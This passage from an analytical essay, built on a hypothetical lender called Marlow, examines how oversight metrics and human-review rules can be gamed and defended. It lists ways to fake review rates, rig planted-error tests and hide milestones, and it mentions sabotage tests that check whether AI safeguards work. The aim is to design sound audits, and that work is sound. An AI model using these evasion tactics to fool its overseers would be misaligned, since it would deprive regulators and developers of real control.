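Even an accurate headcount is weak evidence of human control. Chan and colleagues expect that the number of researchers at an AI company could stay high or even rise while AI takes over most of the work, because the company would still need people for the few tasks that AI can't do. A lender could similarly employ 134 reviewers who always follow the software's advice.

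### Planted errors

A seeded-error test is harder to fake because it measures whether reviewers catch mistakes. But Marlow could still pass easily if it ran the test itself. It could plant obvious errors (such as an applicant aged 140), give the test files to its best reviewers, or email everyone to say which week the test would run. Sending that email would take much less work than Volkswagen's cheating, for which engineers wrote software to recognise the emissions test.

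Marlow could also repeat the test until it got lucky. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of 200 planted errors, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200)

or about 7 percentage points. Suppose the pass mark is 65 per cent and Marlow's reviewers truly catch 60 per cent. They have about one chance in twelve of passing a single test. If Marlow runs five tests and reports only the best, its chance rises to more than one in three.

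The rate of real errors provides a check on results from planted ones. Suppose outside experts re-decide a large random sample and find that 2 per cent of the software's recommendations are wrong. If Marlow's reviewers catch real errors at the 90 per cent rate measured in its test, they should override at least 1.8 per cent of recommendations, or 1,440 out of 80,000. If its records show only 400 overrides, the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, or the reviewers were more alert during the test.

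AI developers could run a similar test by telling an AI system to sabotage research in a closed environment and counting how many attempts their safeguards catch. Chan and colleagues include this among their metrics but point out that companies with strong results might share them selectively.

### Contractors and early automation

Marlow could also reach 80 per cent by relocating decisions. It could pass 62,500 applications a month to a partner company too small for the rule to cover, and let the partner's software decide them. Marlow's reviewers would then cover 30,000 of the remaining 37,500. British banks moved business to companies outside the corset in much the same way in the 1970s. The regulator can prevent this by assigning each decision to the lender whose customer it affects, wherever the software runs. European law already gives some support to this approach, since the EU's Court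 of Justice treated a credit agency's score as a decision when a lender relied heavily on it.

Marlow could also use contractors as reviewers. At £1 a file, 50,000 extra reviews would cost £50,000 a month, compared with £420,000 for 84 employees. Contractors paid by the file have an incentive to hurry, but some might still be good at the job, so the regulator should include them in the planted-error test rather than ban them.

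Other rules might limit how fast oversight declines instead of setting a fixed level. Suppose the regulator steps in if a lender's review share drops more than 10 points below its level on 1 January. Marlow, at 30 per cent, could fall to 20 per cent without triggering action. If it automates early and reviews only 15 per cent of decisions by January, it could fall to 5 per cent. British banks that expected the corset to return had a similar reason to expand before the starting date. Mehta sees a similar risk that AI developers might race to pass a capability milestone, or conceal having passed it, if stricter safeguards applied only afterwards.

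In Marlow's case the rule would have sped up the decline it was meant to slow. The regulator could use an earlier year as the baseline, but until someone asked, many firms kept no reliable record of how many automated decisions people reviewed. It could also add a fixed minimum, so that a firm would gain less from a low baseline.

### Triggers for a whole industry or country

A government might promise to restrict automated lending once people review fewer than half of all loan decisions nationwide. If the country's lenders make 20 million decisions a month, Marlow would raise the national share by only a quarter of a percentage point if it increased its own share from 30 to 80 per cent. This would cost Marlow £5 million a year, and every competitor would share the benefit. For the same reason, Marlow would gain almost nothing by filing a false return, especially if a statistics office kept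 individual returns confidential.

Firms should therefore game national figures less than figures that trigger action against a single firm. But Marlow would also have no reason to review more loans, so the national share could keep falling while every lender waited for the others. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics register automation only after it has happened, when there may be little time to act.

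This protection against gaming depends on having many firms. If one AI developer does a quarter of its industry's research and understates its automation by 20 points, the industry figure falls by 5 points. Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index that would track how fast the compute-at-risk scores of the most important AI developers are growing. A rapid rise could lead to stricter safeguards for all of them. Because the index would cover so few companies, each could move it noticeably, and all would benefit if it stayed low.

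A trade association can win changes to definitions that a single lender couldn't. If it persuades the government that one signature may cover a batch of 50 similar loans, every member's review share goes up without anyone filing a false return. The members also share the cost of lobbying. Industries do contest how regulators measure them. The banks' associations disputed the evidence for window-dressing, and the car companies asked California to count fewer takeovers. Some of their arguments are sound, and batch approval may also be sensible when 50 applications are nearly identical.

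Mehta would make officials disclose private meetings with companies and wait before taking jobs at them. A statistics office could also publish the indicator under both the old and new definitions for several years, to show how much of a rise came from the change in definition.

Officials may also welcome a generous definition if it spares them a difficult decision. Mehta would use the surge index only as a reference point. When it rose, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten safeguards, and explain why, but could choose either way. This gives firms less reason to stay just below a threshold, but makes it easier for officials to do nothing.

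### When real review costs less than faking it

Thresholds can lead firms to provide real oversight if it costs them less than faking it. Marlow would pay about £5 million a year for 84 reviewers. If the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of catching false reviews in any year and would fine Marlow £10 million, faking costs an average of £2 million a year, and Marlow will be tempted to do it. If random checks raise the chance to 60 per cent, the average cost rises to £6 million and hiring the reviewers becomes cheaper.

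Real review also has some value to Marlow. The extra reviewers catch 605 more errors a month than before the rule. If each error would have cost Marlow £500 in unpaid loans or lost customers, the reviewers save it £3.6 million a year, and their net cost is £1.4 million. Even a 20 per cent chance of the £10 million fine is then enough to make hiring them worthwhile.

A firm has less reason to review decisions carefully when it benefits from the mistakes. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals, so better review makes it pay out more. Nominal review should therefore be more common in insurance denials than in loan approvals, where the lender bears much of the cost of its own mistakes. This is an inference from the incentives, and nobody has compared the two industries directly.

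The fall in deaths under the four-hour target in English emergency departments is the best evidence that a crude threshold can work. In Gujarat, factories reduced their pollution once their auditors had reason to tell the truth. Accountability may also make individual reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt answerable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

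Penalties only work against firms that break a rule. If the law lets Marlow choose which decisions count as consequential, Marlow can openly exclude 62,500 of them without risking a fine. The regulator has to prevent this through the wording of the rule.

### Design options

A regulator can check reviews by drawing files at random and having outsiders examine them. If a share f of the reviews would fail a proper examination, the chance that n random checks find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan their audits. At a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 checks give a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure, but at 5 per cent the same chance takes 90 checks. A single failure doesn't reveal the overall rate, so they treat it as a reason to look more closely.

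The auditors also try to stop staff from cramming by preparing in secret, giving little notice of the meeting, and asking what the staff understood when they approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. A loan file is much simpler than a research project, so a lender's regulator could do many more checks in the same time.

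Outside examiners need independence as well as access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. To avoid helping competitors, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers learn more than they would from the company alone, but they must take much of the reasoning on trust. A regulator that sees the full evidence and chooses the examiner avoids part of this problem.

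Planted errors work best if the regulator designs them and keeps the timing secret. If one in every hundred files is planted, Marlow's 30,000 monthly reviews would include 300 planted files, so a test using 200 would take about three weeks. Halving the 7-point margin of error would take 800 planted files and nearly three months. The true margin is wider if a few careless reviewers account for most of the misses. The regulator also needs a safe way to put false applications into a lender's system, and the lender's technical staff might learn to recognise them.

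Graded consequences reward partial progress. Suppose Marlow can afford only 40 extra reviewers, enough to review 54 per cent of its decisions. Under the 80 per cent rule it would still lose its software, so it might as well fake the figure or hire nobody. If it instead paid a charge of £120,000 a year for each point below 80 per cent, the 40 reviewers would cost £2.4 million in pay and save about £2.9 million in charges. But Marlow would also save £120,000 for each point it gained by shortening reviews or relabelling decisions. In the earlier calculation, smaller steps made bank surcharges less wrong but did not reduce the total amount of gaming, and the same would probably happen here.

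The regulator could also collect secondary measures that it doesn't publish, such as how often appeals succeed or whether reviewers open the attached documents. Penalties based on them would have the same advantages and drawbacks as a secret stress test, and the measures would become less secret as firms compared notes after each inspection.

Using indicators only to decide which firms to inspect is easier to defend. Bodkin and colleagues take this approach with records of how staff question, correct and inspect the work of AI agents. A drop in these activities would prompt an audit, but only the audit could lead to a penalty. The regulator could compare the indicators with the audit results and stop using those that failed to predict poor understanding. Some inspections should still be random, because firms that learned which indicators trigger audits could otherwise avoid them altogether.
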